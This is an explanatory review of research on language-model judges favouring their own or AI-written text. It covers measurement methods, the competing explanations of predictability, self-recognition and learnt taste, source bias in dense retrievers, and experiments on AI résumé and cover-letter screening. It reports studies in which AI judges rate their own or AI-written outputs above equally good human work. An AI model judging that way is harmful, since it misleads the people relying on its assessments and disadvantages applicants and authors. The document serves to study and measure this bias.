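Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three models as the separate judge: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They treat a judge's score for a text as the text's true quality plus any bias. Let *δ* be the amount by which the judge's own answer is better than its rival, and *b* the judge's bias towards its own answer. The measure of self-preference is the average of

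σ(*δ* + *b*) − σ(*δ*),

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning. The first term is how often the judge picks its own answer, and the second is how often a fair judge would. In practice, the researchers subtract the panel's rate from the judge's.

Comparing a model's verdicts with a panel's can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3 per cent against Llama 3.1 70B's answers, but the panel gave them 54.5 per cent, so by the panel's standard Qwen slightly underrated its own work. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50 per cent, and a comparison with that figure alone would have suggested that Qwen favoured itself.

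The same bias looks smaller when the answers are further apart in quality, as when a strong model faces a weak one. With *b* at 0.5, a judge's win rate for its own answer rises by 12 points if the two answers are equally good, but by only 4 points if its own answer is better by 2. The panel is also only a stand-in for quality. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the panel preferred the larger of two Llama models 66 per cent of the time and people did so 63 per cent of the time, but the panel and people agreed on only 74 of the pairs.

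A panel of models is also a poor standard for testing whether models prefer AI-written text. If all models favour AI text, so does the panel, and subtracting its scores from a judge's removes the shared bias along with the differences in quality. The method can show whether a judge rates its own text higher than other models rate it, but not whether models as a group favour AI text over human text.

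### Rewriting both texts in one style

If style drives the preference, giving both texts the same style should weaken it. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in a style they called "attractive", and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for this test. In two versions of Llama 3.1 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, self-preference fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points in the larger model and from 18.7 to 7.2 points in the smaller one.

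Those are cuts of about 60 per cent, though Żatuchin puts the study's overall cut at a third to a half. Either way, style seems to account for a good part of the self-preference in this experiment, and content or leftover traces of style may account for the rest.

This interpretation holds only if rewriting changes nothing but style. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that rewriting barely altered the meaning, but a text can keep its meaning and still become clearer or duller. Also, once a model has rewritten a human text, the judge is comparing two pieces of AI prose. If the preference then disappears, style or quality of expression was probably responsible, but the test doesn't show whether the judge was wrong to prefer the original AI wording.

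### Comparing answers of equal quality

Researchers can also avoid the problem by comparing only answers that are about equally good. A fair judge should then show no preference for its own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities. The researchers averaged the scores and treated two answers as equal if their averages differed by no more than 0.25 points.

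Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models. A choice counted only if the model made it with the two answers shown in both orders. To measure bias, the researchers took the share of pairs in which a judge picked its own answer and subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the same judge picked a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1 per cent of pairs against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, a bias of almost 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in only 19.3 per cent against a baseline of 42.2 per cent, a bias of about 23 points against itself.

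An average across all 20 judges would hide how strong some of their preferences were, because the eight that favoured themselves and the nine that favoured others nearly cancel out.

Some judges have low self-preference scores because they can't tell which answer is better, not because they are fair. Yang and colleagues also gave each judge 100 pairs of answers in which one was at least 2.5 points better, and seven of the 20 judges picked the better answer less than 80 per cent of the time. Llama 3.2 3B got 51 per cent right, about the same as guessing. It also almost never picked the same answer when the order was swapped, so its self-preference score of nearly zero is little evidence of fairness. Of the 13 judges that reached 80 per cent, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points and three fell in between.

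The answers treated as equal may not have been equally good. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. Averaging the two scores reduces this error but does not remove it. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and their grouping agreed with the automatic method on 79.8 per cent of pairs, a fair result given that the researchers deliberately chose hard cases. The main findings also held when the researchers made the margin stricter or looser.

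The baseline also does not remove every difference in taste, although Yang and colleagues intend it to cancel general preferences for length or style. A judge that always picks the longer answer, and always writes the longest one, would pick its own answer every time. In pairs of other models' answers, any given answer would be the longer one only half the time. The method would therefore report a bias of 50 points, even though the judge's choices don't depend on who wrote the answers. This would still count as self-preference under the definition used here, because length is not quality, but it would not show that the judge had recognised its own work.

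### Is the judge favouring itself or just guessing?

A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a right one may simply be unable to tell which is right. If it could not solve the problem, it may struggle to mark it too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tests this by replacing the judge's own answer with another model's answer that is also wrong. The judge has no answer of its own to favour, but the question is just as hard. Self-preference is then the difference

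*s*(own wrong answer) − *s*(another model's wrong answer),

where *s* is the probability that the judge picks that answer over the same better one. If a judge picks its own wrong answers 50 per cent of the time and other models' wrong answers 45 per cent of the time, only 5 points count as self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues devised the test and used it to re-examine four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by both Chen groups. They covered 16 models and more than 37,000 comparisons. On subjective tasks, other models decided which answer was worse. The table shows a few of the results.

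| Judge | Task | Picks its own inferior answer | Difference from other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | General requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

After this correction, only 10.4 per cent of the self-preference in the earlier studies remained on average, and about half of the results were still statistically significant. Uncertainty about hard questions could explain most of the apparent favouritism, but not all of it.

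Chen, Wang and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen model a self-preference score of 41.7 points, by far the highest among the Qwen models they compared by size, and concluded that larger models are less biased. But the smallest model picked inferior answers about half the time, whether they were its own or another model's, as it would if it were guessing. A judge that guesses will pick bad answers too often whoever wrote them, so if its own answers are usually bad, the guessing looks like self-preference.

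Larger models can still favour their own work when it is worse. Qwen2.5 72B favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points in maths, although the test included only 20 such answers. On factual questions, seven of the 11 judges still showed a significant self-preference, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had shown none in maths. GPT-4, by contrast, was less likely to pick its own inferior news summaries than those of other models.

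The correction also casts doubt on one remedy, which is to have judges reason step by step before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they did this. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control, the benefit became inconsistent, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more. Reasoning may have made the judges better at marking in general without making them less partial to their own work.

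The test assumes that, authorship aside, a judge is equally likely to choose either wrong answer. But a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it still rates that answer as correct, not because it recognises or favours its own writing. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise.

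Because the test compares a judge's own answers with those of other models, a judge that favours all AI text equally will pass it. A test for AI-authorship preference would need to replace the AI texts with weak human ones. In the example of 100 pairs, the judge picked a worse AI text over a better human one in 23 of 40 cases. If it also picked a worse human text over the same better one in 20 of 40 cases, poor judgement would account for most of its mistakes, and authorship could explain only 3 of the 23.

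## Why models favour machine-written text

A judge usually has only the text to go on, so its preference must normally come from something in the wording. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The judge may give higher scores to text it can easily predict, it may recognise its own writing, or training may have given the judge and the writer the same stylistic preferences. Recognising its own writing could only raise a judge's scores for its own text. The other two could raise scores for any model's text, which makes them harder to tell apart.

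### Predictable text

A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Perplexity* measures how surprising the actual tokens are to that model. For a text of *n* tokens, where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave the first token, *p*₂ the second and so on,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

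Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities average −1.39, so the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would be the same if the model had chosen each token from four equally likely ones.

A text's perplexity depends on the model, because each model assigns its own probabilities. In an experiment by Awuni and colleagues on four model families, judges gave answers from their own family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, and answers from other families −1.38. These averages correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

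A chatbot writes mostly with tokens to which it assigns high probability, and a judge model trained on much the same data will probably assign them high probability too. If judges rate predictable text more highly, they should favour AI text in general and their own text most of all.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested this on a public collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred another model's. This 52-point gap, a quality-adjusted measure of self-preference, was the largest among the eight judges. Three of the eight slightly underrated their own answers.

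The researchers then calculated each answer's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text was to the judge. They grouped the pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with people's in each group. Some preference for predictable text is reasonable, since garbled answers are both unpredictable and bad. But four of the six judges in this test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did.

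Wataoka and colleagues also compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. If authorship mattered in itself, a judge should choose its own answer more often than another model's equally predictable one. Four of the six judges chose both at about the same rate. The researchers concluded that self-preference may simply be a preference for familiar text, since each judge's own answers were, on average, more predictable to it.

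This second test excluded GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because the researchers could not obtain the probabilities they needed. The six judges tested were small, early models, although Llama 2 and Llama 3 models later showed the same tendency. All the answers came from chatbots, so the test does not show whether predictability leads judges to prefer AI text to human text.

Awuni and colleagues found a similar link for model families. They estimated how much an answer benefited from coming from the judge's own family, after allowing for quality, style and length. When they also allowed for how predictable the answer was to the judge, the effect fell by 61 per cent but remained statistically significant. A general measure of how similar two answers were in meaning and style did not predict the judges' choices, though it would miss details such as the use of lists.

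Predictability does not necessarily cause 61 per cent of the favouritism. Awuni and colleagues point out that something else, such as shared training, could make a family's text both easier for the judge to predict and more likely to be favoured. They also measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer. They suggest a stronger experiment that would change how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same.

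### Recognising its own writing

*Self-recognition* is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. Panickssery and colleagues suggested in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that this ability leads to self-preference. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles that also had human summaries. Each model then saw two summaries of the same article, one of them its own. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in the other, the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

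The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Their preference for their own summaries also rose, roughly linearly with their recognition scores, even on news articles from a different source. The relationship also held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of two summaries or counting their vowels.

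This is better evidence than a simple correlation, because the researchers changed the models' ability to recognise their own summaries and found that the models' preference for those summaries changed too. They also checked whether training had made the models write better summaries, which would have justified the higher marks, and found no sign that it had. But they acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference. Both tests asked the model to choose one of two summaries, so a model trained to pick its own in one test may have done the same in the other.

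Some of this "self-recognition" may just be the ability to tell AI text from human text. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. Before further training, Llama 2 could do that but could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent self-recognition in ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model wrote questions whose answers should help it identify itself, like a bank's security questions. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose. Each then had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

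When asked which of two answers was their own, the models seem to have picked the one they rated higher rather than recognising their own work. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 per cent of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30 per cent of the time, much worse than guessing. Across the ten models, weaker ones tended to claim the answers of stronger ones. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers instead asked which answer each model preferred.

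The link between recognition and preference may have another explanation. If a model treats "which did you write?" as "which is better?", its answers to the two questions will agree even if it cannot recognise its own writing. This could explain the correlation in models not trained to recognise their own text, but it explains less well why training a model to recognise its own summaries also raised its preference for them.

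Newer models do no better at identifying which model wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write stories, explanations and opinion essays. Each model then read one text at a time and had to name its author from a list of the ten. They were right 10.3 per cent of the time on texts of about 100 words and 10.9 per cent on texts of about 500 words, against 10 per cent for guessing. When asked only whether they had written a text, they averaged 82 per cent on the short texts and 72 per cent on the long ones, while a model that always answered "no" would have scored 90 per cent.

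The models named a GPT or Claude model as the author in 94 per cent of their guesses for short texts and 97.7 per cent for long ones, though these two families had written only 40 per cent of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated good writing with GPT and Claude. In one explanation, GPT-5 ruled itself out as the author on the grounds that OpenAI had not released it yet.

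These studies may disagree partly because they used different formats. Panickssery and colleagues mostly had a model compare two summaries of one article, while Bai and colleagues showed it a single text. When Panickssery and colleagues showed summaries one at a time, only GPT-4 could identify authors with any real accuracy. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Laine and colleagues with mixed results, though some models clearly beat chance. The paper's own experiments suggest that a model can sometimes detect words it did not intend to write by checking them against its earlier internal state, but a judge that reads a résumé in a new conversation has no such state to check.

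### Recognising AI writing in general

A model acting as a judge might recognise a text as typical of chatbots without identifying which chatbot wrote it. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written a series of one-sentence news summaries. It answered yes for its own summaries about 85 to 88 per cent of the time. It was about as confident that it had written summaries by its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and text by other instruction-tuned models. It almost never claimed human writing as its own.

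Llama also labelled famous passages it had memorised, such as lines from Shakespeare, as not its own, although they were highly predictable to it. Predictability alone therefore cannot explain which texts it claims. Resemblance to the ordinary voice of an AI assistant seems to matter more. When Llama wrote in the character of a librarian, it later labelled 89 per cent of the text as its own, compared with 5 per cent when it had written as a pirate.

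This kind of recognition could in principle lead a judge to prefer AI-written text, because the judge would treat all chatbot prose as its own. But the judge would also have to give higher scores to text it recognised as its own, and G. did not ask the model to rate the summaries. The experiment also covered only one model and about 30 summaries of each kind.

A model can also react to its own text without being able to identify it when asked. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured *entropy*, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token before it sees it. Five models from different developers each read answers to the same 20 questions, and every model was more certain while reading its own answers than any other model's. The models could also report when someone else had written part of their response, but that ability relied on a different internal mechanism.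 Tests that ask a model who wrote a text may therefore miss this sensitivity. It could still affect the scores the model gives, but the study did not measure whether it does.

### A taste learnt in training

After a model has learnt to predict text, developers train it further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better. If the people giving those judgements like a certain style, such as a polite opening and a tidy list, the model learns to write that way. When the same model acts as a judge, it may favour answers in that style. Models from different companies could favour the same style because their developers trained them in similar ways.

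Wataoka and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it could not see physical objects. Neither answer had a factual error. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. The researchers suggest that, when two answers are about equally good, GPT-4 may favour the one that better follows the rules of conduct it learnt in training.

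The timing of the entropy effect also points to this later training. G. and Lindsey tested versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from successive stages of its development. Before the model learnt to act as an assistant, it was no more certain when reading its own text than when reading other models' text. After training on example answers, it was more certain when reading its own, but only if the text was placed where the assistant's reply would go. The next stage, which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, extended the effect to text placed elsewhere. This matters for judging because the texts a judge compares normally appear in the user's message.

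If models learned to favour machine-written text from people's ratings, people should favour it too. Yet in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, people mostly rejected the AI adverts that the models preferred. One possible explanation is that people rate chatbot replies, where they welcome an orderly and thorough style, and models carry that preference over to adverts, where readers want something else. People's preference for GPT-4's paper abstracts fits this explanation, but Laurito and colleagues did not trace the models' preference back to ratings.

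Models can also acquire a style from one another, because developers often train new models on text that older models wrote. Suppose a small company trains its chatbot on thousands of GPT-4 answers. An applicant uses that chatbot to write her résumé, and the employer screens it with GPT-4. The résumé may resemble GPT-4's own writing even though GPT-4 did not write it. Li, Sun and colleagues use the term *preference leakage* for the contamination that arises when the judge and the source of a model's training data are the same or related. According to Żatuchin, they found that judges favoured related models, whether the link was inherited training data or a common model family.

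Preference leakage makes it harder to separate self-preference from AI-authorship preference. If most chatbots have been trained on the output of a few leading models, a judge that prefers its own style will favour nearly all of them. Bai and colleagues suggest that training on GPT and Claude text might also explain why the models in their study attribute so much text to those families. But they say it is unclear why such training would lead a model to name GPT as the author.

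### Search systems as a test case

Ideally, researchers would test whether training creates the preference by training the same judge on different data and comparing the results. That is expensive with a large chatbot but practical with a search system such as a *dense retriever*. It turns the search query and every passage into lists of numbers, then ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the query's. This ranking serves as its judgment and determines what a reader sees first.

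In 2024, Dai and colleagues introduced the term *source bias* for the tendency of retrievers to rank AI-written passages above human-written passages with the same meaning. Others then reported similar preferences for AI-made images and videos. In *Perplexity Trap* (2025), Wang and colleagues proposed that retrievers overrate AI text because it tends to be predictable, and retrievers treat predictability (low perplexity) as a sign of relevance.

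Xion and Nejdl (2026) point out in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* that earlier studies had examined only finished retrievers. The four retrievers they re-tested had all been trained on MS MARCO, a large general-purpose set of search data, so the bias might come from that training rather than from retrievers as such.

The researchers used two collections of human-written passages, one for checking scientific claims (SciFact) and one for answering general questions (NQ320K). Llama 2 had rewritten every passage while keeping its meaning, and the researchers ran searches over the human and AI versions together. The table shows results for one retriever, Contriever, after different kinds of further training. Each pair of figures shows how often the top result was the human version of the right passage and how often it was the AI version.

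| Further training of Contriever | SciFact: human / AI | NQ320K: human / AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% / 22.7% | 23.5% / 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 24.0% / 31.0% | 25.9% / 32.5% |
| Human passages from the same collection | 26.0% / 30.7% | 41.7% / 14.6% |
| AI versions of those passages | 20.0% / 36.0% | 22.1% / 36.7% |

Contriever at first favoured human text in both collections, but after training on MS MARCO it favoured AI text in both. The effect of the training text is clearest in the NQ320K results. Training on the human passages gave human text a lead of 27 points, while training on AI versions of the same passages gave AI text a lead of almost 15. The retriever's design was the same each time.

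Three other retrievers went through the same training, which makes eight combinations of retriever and collection. AI text led in four of the eight before further training, in seven after training on MS MARCO, and in seven after training on AI versions. The exception both times was AugTriever Hybrid TQGen+ on NQ320K. It strongly favoured AI text at first, but slightly favoured human text after training on MS MARCO and still favoured human text after training on the AI versions.

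The kind of author a retriever trains on doesn't fully explain which text it favours. Training on human passages from SciFact left three of the four retrievers favouring AI text. Xion and Nejdl leave open why some human-written training data have this effect and others don't. The large lead for human text on NQ320K may also partly reflect familiarity with particular passages, since the training and test passages came from the same collection.

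The researchers also tested the perplexity explanation by checking, for each matched pair, whether the version that was more predictable to the retriever also got the higher relevance score. If retrievers rewarded predictability, this should happen well over half the time. In the two retrievers they checked, it happened close to 50 per cent of the time or less. On SciFact, the rate was 42.2 per cent for the original Contriever and 46.1 per cent after training on MS MARCO, which had made Contriever favour AI text.

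These figures count against the perplexity trap, but the measurement behind them may be unreliable. A retriever no longer predicts words, so the researchers had to reattach the word-predicting part of an older model, which may not work well with a retriever that training has since changed. The result also concerns relevance to a query, while a model judge usually rates quality. It therefore does not refute the findings of Wataoka and colleagues on chatbots, but it does show that a system can favour AI text without consistently favouring predictable text.

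### Which explanation fits a taste shared by many models?

A model's recognition of its own writing is the weakest explanation for the general preference for AI text. It cannot explain why five models all chose GPT-4's adverts over human ones, since four of them had not written the adverts. It might explain any extra preference a model has for its own text, but that preference was small or absent in the same experiment. Recognition of AI writing in general fits the results better, though there is less evidence for it.

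Predictability explains a shared preference more easily, because models trained on similar data should find similar text predictable. But if it were the whole explanation, judges should like their own text best. In Żatuchin's figures for the advert experiment, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's adverts more often than its own. Nobody measured the perplexity of those adverts, but GPT-3.5 would normally find its own writing more predictable. Predictability alone also doesn't easily explain why nine judges in the study by Yang and colleagues marked down their own answers.

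A stylistic preference learnt in training fits these results best. GPT-4's adverts may have used more of a style that all five models had learnt to favour. When Chen, Wang and colleagues rewrote both answers in one style, self-preference fell sharply in two Llama models, as expected if judges respond to style. Żatuchin also cites Wu and colleagues, who derived rules for the kinds of web content that Gemini, GPT and Claude favour and found that between 79 and 84 per cent of the rules applied to all three. According to Żatuchin, *LLMs are biased evaluators but not biased for retrieval augmented generation* (2025) found self-preference when the prompt asked about style but none when the task depended on facts.

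Learnt taste and predictability may also be parts of one process. A model trained on thousands of answers in one style will predict that style easily, and may also have learnt to rate it highly. Predictability and scores would then be correlated even if predictability had no effect on the score. The correlations found by Wataoka and colleagues and by Awuni and colleagues therefore cannot show whether predictability itself raises scores.

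The strongest causal evidence that models learn this taste from their training text comes from experiments on retrievers, the only ones in which researchers changed the training text and saw the preference between human and AI writing reverse. For chatbots that act as judges, the evidence is mostly that the explanation fits the pattern of results. A direct test would train two copies of one chatbot, one on human answers and the other on AI versions with the same content, and then have both judge the same pairs of human and AI texts. If one copy preferred the human texts and the other preferred the AI texts, training data would be the cause. If both preferred the AI texts equally, the preference would have to come from something the copies shared, such as their earlier training or the quality of the texts.

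## Screening job applicants

Employers use software at almost every stage of hiring, from writing the job advert to predicting which employees will leave. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), researchers have paid most attention to résumé screening because it is the first algorithm an applicant meets. Many screening systems extract skills and dates from each résumé and calculate how well it matches the job description, without using a chatbot. Employers can also have a language model judge résumés, and the experiments on favouritism in hiring test this approach.

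### How many employers screen with AI

The available figures on employers' use of AI in hiring come from industry surveys, not official statistics or academic research. In Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go*, 39 per cent of the North American employers in an annual recruiting benchmark said they used AI to screen, match or rank applicants. These employers chose to take part, so they may not be typical. Resume Genius surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and members of hiring teams, and reports that 87 per cent of hiring managers used AI somewhere in recruitment, most often to screen résumés (58 per cent).

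Surveys disagree widely about how often software rejects applicants on its own. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers another Resume Genius survey, in which 6 per cent of hiring managers said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. But WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of respondents said AI automatically rejects applicants before a person sees them. That survey covered 1,000 US human resources employees, according to MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since an "automatic rejection" could be a simple filter for a missing licence. Resume Genius and MyPerfectResume sell help with résumés, so they benefit if applicants worry about software.

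These figures suggest that AI screening is common, but none of them separates language models from older software, so they do not show how many employers use a language model to judge applicants.

### The résumé experiment

The best-known experiment on favouritism in hiring is by Xu and colleagues. They took résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building website, that real job seekers had written before chatbots became widespread. They removed résumés with no summary at the top, which left 2,245 from 24 job categories.

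Nine models each read the résumés without their summaries and wrote new summaries of 30 to 80 words. The rest of each résumé stayed the same. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, in random order, and named the stronger candidate. The prompt did not include a job description. Both summaries described the same person, so neither candidate was stronger.

The six larger models chose their own summaries more than 96 per cent of the time, which gives raw selection gaps of over 92 points. The researchers then corrected for measured text features, as described earlier. The table shows the shares implied by their corrected estimates, rounded to whole numbers. The near-even split for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, may reflect guessing rather than fairness.

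| Judge | Picks its own summary | Gap over the human summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 82 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 79 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 78 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 72 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 68 points |
| GPT-4-turbo | 83% | 67 points |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 28 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% | 12 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | −1 point |

The researchers report a bias of 67 to 82 per cent for the larger models, which is the gap between how often a model picks its own summary and how often it picks the human one. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means that it picks its own summary about 91 per cent of the time and the human one about 9 per cent. In this two-way choice, applicants who use GPT-4o would win about ten times as often as those with human-written summaries, not 82 per cent more often. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job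 applications written by certain AI models*, misread the gap as a rate, writing that models favour their own résumés "67–82% of the time". The correct range is 83 to 91 per cent.

The published range has also changed. Xu and colleagues' October 2025 conference abstract gives 68 to 92 per cent. A later version gives the lower range, and was still a working paper in June 2026, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026).

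### Did the two summaries say the same thing?

The samples printed in the study suggest that the human and AI summaries don't convey the same information, although the experiment assumes they do. The human summary mostly describes the applicant's attitude and the kind of job they want. GPT-4o's version mentions a university degree, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. The model could include these facts because it was given the rest of the résumé.

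The human summaries also varied far more in length, from 3 words to 1,216, while GPT-4o-mini's ran from 49 to 79. Numbers, which often signal a concrete achievement, appeared in 37 per cent of the human summaries and 49 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. A judge has good reason to prefer a summary that says more about the person. The statistical correction may remove some of this advantage, but probably not all. An unknown part of the 67 to 82 points may therefore arise because GPT-4o-mini's summaries were more informative.

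The human readers' judgements described earlier do not establish whether the models favour their own summaries for reasons other than quality. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 each chose their own summary even when the readers thought the human-written one was as good or better, which gave a quality-adjusted gap of 100 points, the largest possible. But this gap is based on at most 30 pairs for each model, and only the pairs in which the readers did not prefer the AI summary could reveal a bias.

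The readers and the models also answered different questions. The readers, who could open the original résumé, judged which summary represented it better, while the models judged which candidate was stronger. A reader might therefore prefer a plain summary that fits the résumé well, even if a model might reasonably infer more ability from one that lists more achievements.

### Choosing between two models' résumés

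Xu and colleagues tested with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 whether it helps applicants to use the same chatbot as the employer. The results were weaker and less consistent than those for human-written summaries.

DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries over Llama 3.3's 84 per cent of the time and over GPT-4o's 64 per cent of the time. GPT-4o chose its own over Llama 3.3's 73 per cent of the time. But when comparing its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's 69 per cent of the time, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3 itself did. The results for this pair look more like a shared preference for DeepSeek-V3's writing than self-preference.

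After the researchers corrected for measured quality, DeepSeek-V3 still had a modest preference for its own summaries over those by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. GPT-4o had no clear preference for its own summaries over Llama 3.3's, and it still leaned towards DeepSeek-V3's over its own. Llama 3.3 had no clear preference for its own summaries over either of the other models'.

The results changed when the models revised summaries instead of writing new ones, which is closer to asking a chatbot to polish a draft. After the same kind of correction, Llama 3.3 preferred its own revisions to GPT-4o's by 33 points and to DeepSeek-V3's by 6. Polished versions of one draft probably share most of their content, so small differences in wording may matter more. An applicant's choice of chatbot can therefore affect the verdict even when the chatbot only polishes a draft.

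Using any of these chatbots seems to matter more for an applicant than guessing which one the employer uses. The gap between AI and human summaries was at least 67 points for all six larger judges, while the corrected gaps between AI writers were mostly small or statistically unclear.

### From pairs to a shortlist

Employers usually choose from a pool of applicants, so Xu and colleagues also simulated a shortlist. In each run they drew five résumés from one occupation and included two versions of each, one with the human-written summary and one with a summary written by the model acting as judge. The judge read the ten summaries in random order and picked four candidates. If authorship made no difference, it would pick two with human summaries and two with its own, on average. They ran this simulation 30 times for each of the 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 as judges.

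The study reports that candidates whose summaries were written by the same model that judged them were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture and car repair.

It is unclear how the researchers calculated these percentages, because the appendix on the simulation gives the prompt and a chart for each judge but no formula. The percentages can be read in two ways, which imply quite different shortlists. "More likely" suggests a comparison of the two groups' chances of selection, but the study's other measures of bias are differences between shares, and the charts may use the same method.

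| Reported figure | If it compares chances of selection | If it is the difference in shares of the four places |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.2 AI, 1.8 human | 2.5 AI, 1.5 human |
| 60% | 2.5 AI, 1.5 human | 3.2 AI, 0.8 human |

On the first reading, a 60 per cent advantage means an AI version has a 49 per cent chance of selection and a human version has a 31 per cent chance. On the second, the chances are 64 and 16 per cent, so the AI version is four times as likely to be selected.

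On either reading, the preference is weaker than in the paired test. A judge that always put the AI version first would have filled all four places with AI versions, since each pool contained five of them. One likely reason for the weaker preference is that each pool contained five different people, so a judge could prefer a strong applicant's human summary to a weak applicant's AI summary. The paired test never offered that choice.

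The simulation does not show that applicants benefit from using the *same* model as the employer. The pools contained only summaries written by humans or by the judging model, so an applicant who used a different chatbot might have done just as well. Real pools also do not contain two versions of each person, and real screeners normally know what the job is, whereas the simulated screener had to choose the best fit "for the role" without a job description.

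### Adding a CV and a job advert

Pagan and colleagues ran a more realistic test with newer models. They used ten real job adverts, for posts including an accountant, a primary school teacher and a chief financial officer. For each advert they selected 50 real CVs, 25 of them a strong match and 25 a moderate one. Eleven models wrote a cover letter for every candidate. Nine of those models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored each candidate from 1 to 10 on the letter alone, the CV alone, or both.

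The experiment included no human letters, so it tested only whether the choice of AI tool matters. When the judges saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and those by Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. Once the judges also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, the strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points on their CVs alone.

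Self-preference was also small when the CV was available. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters the largest bonus, 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own almost none. Part of each bonus reflects letters that most judges liked. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash favoured its own letters by 0.14 points, but all nine judges favoured those letters by an average of 0.12.

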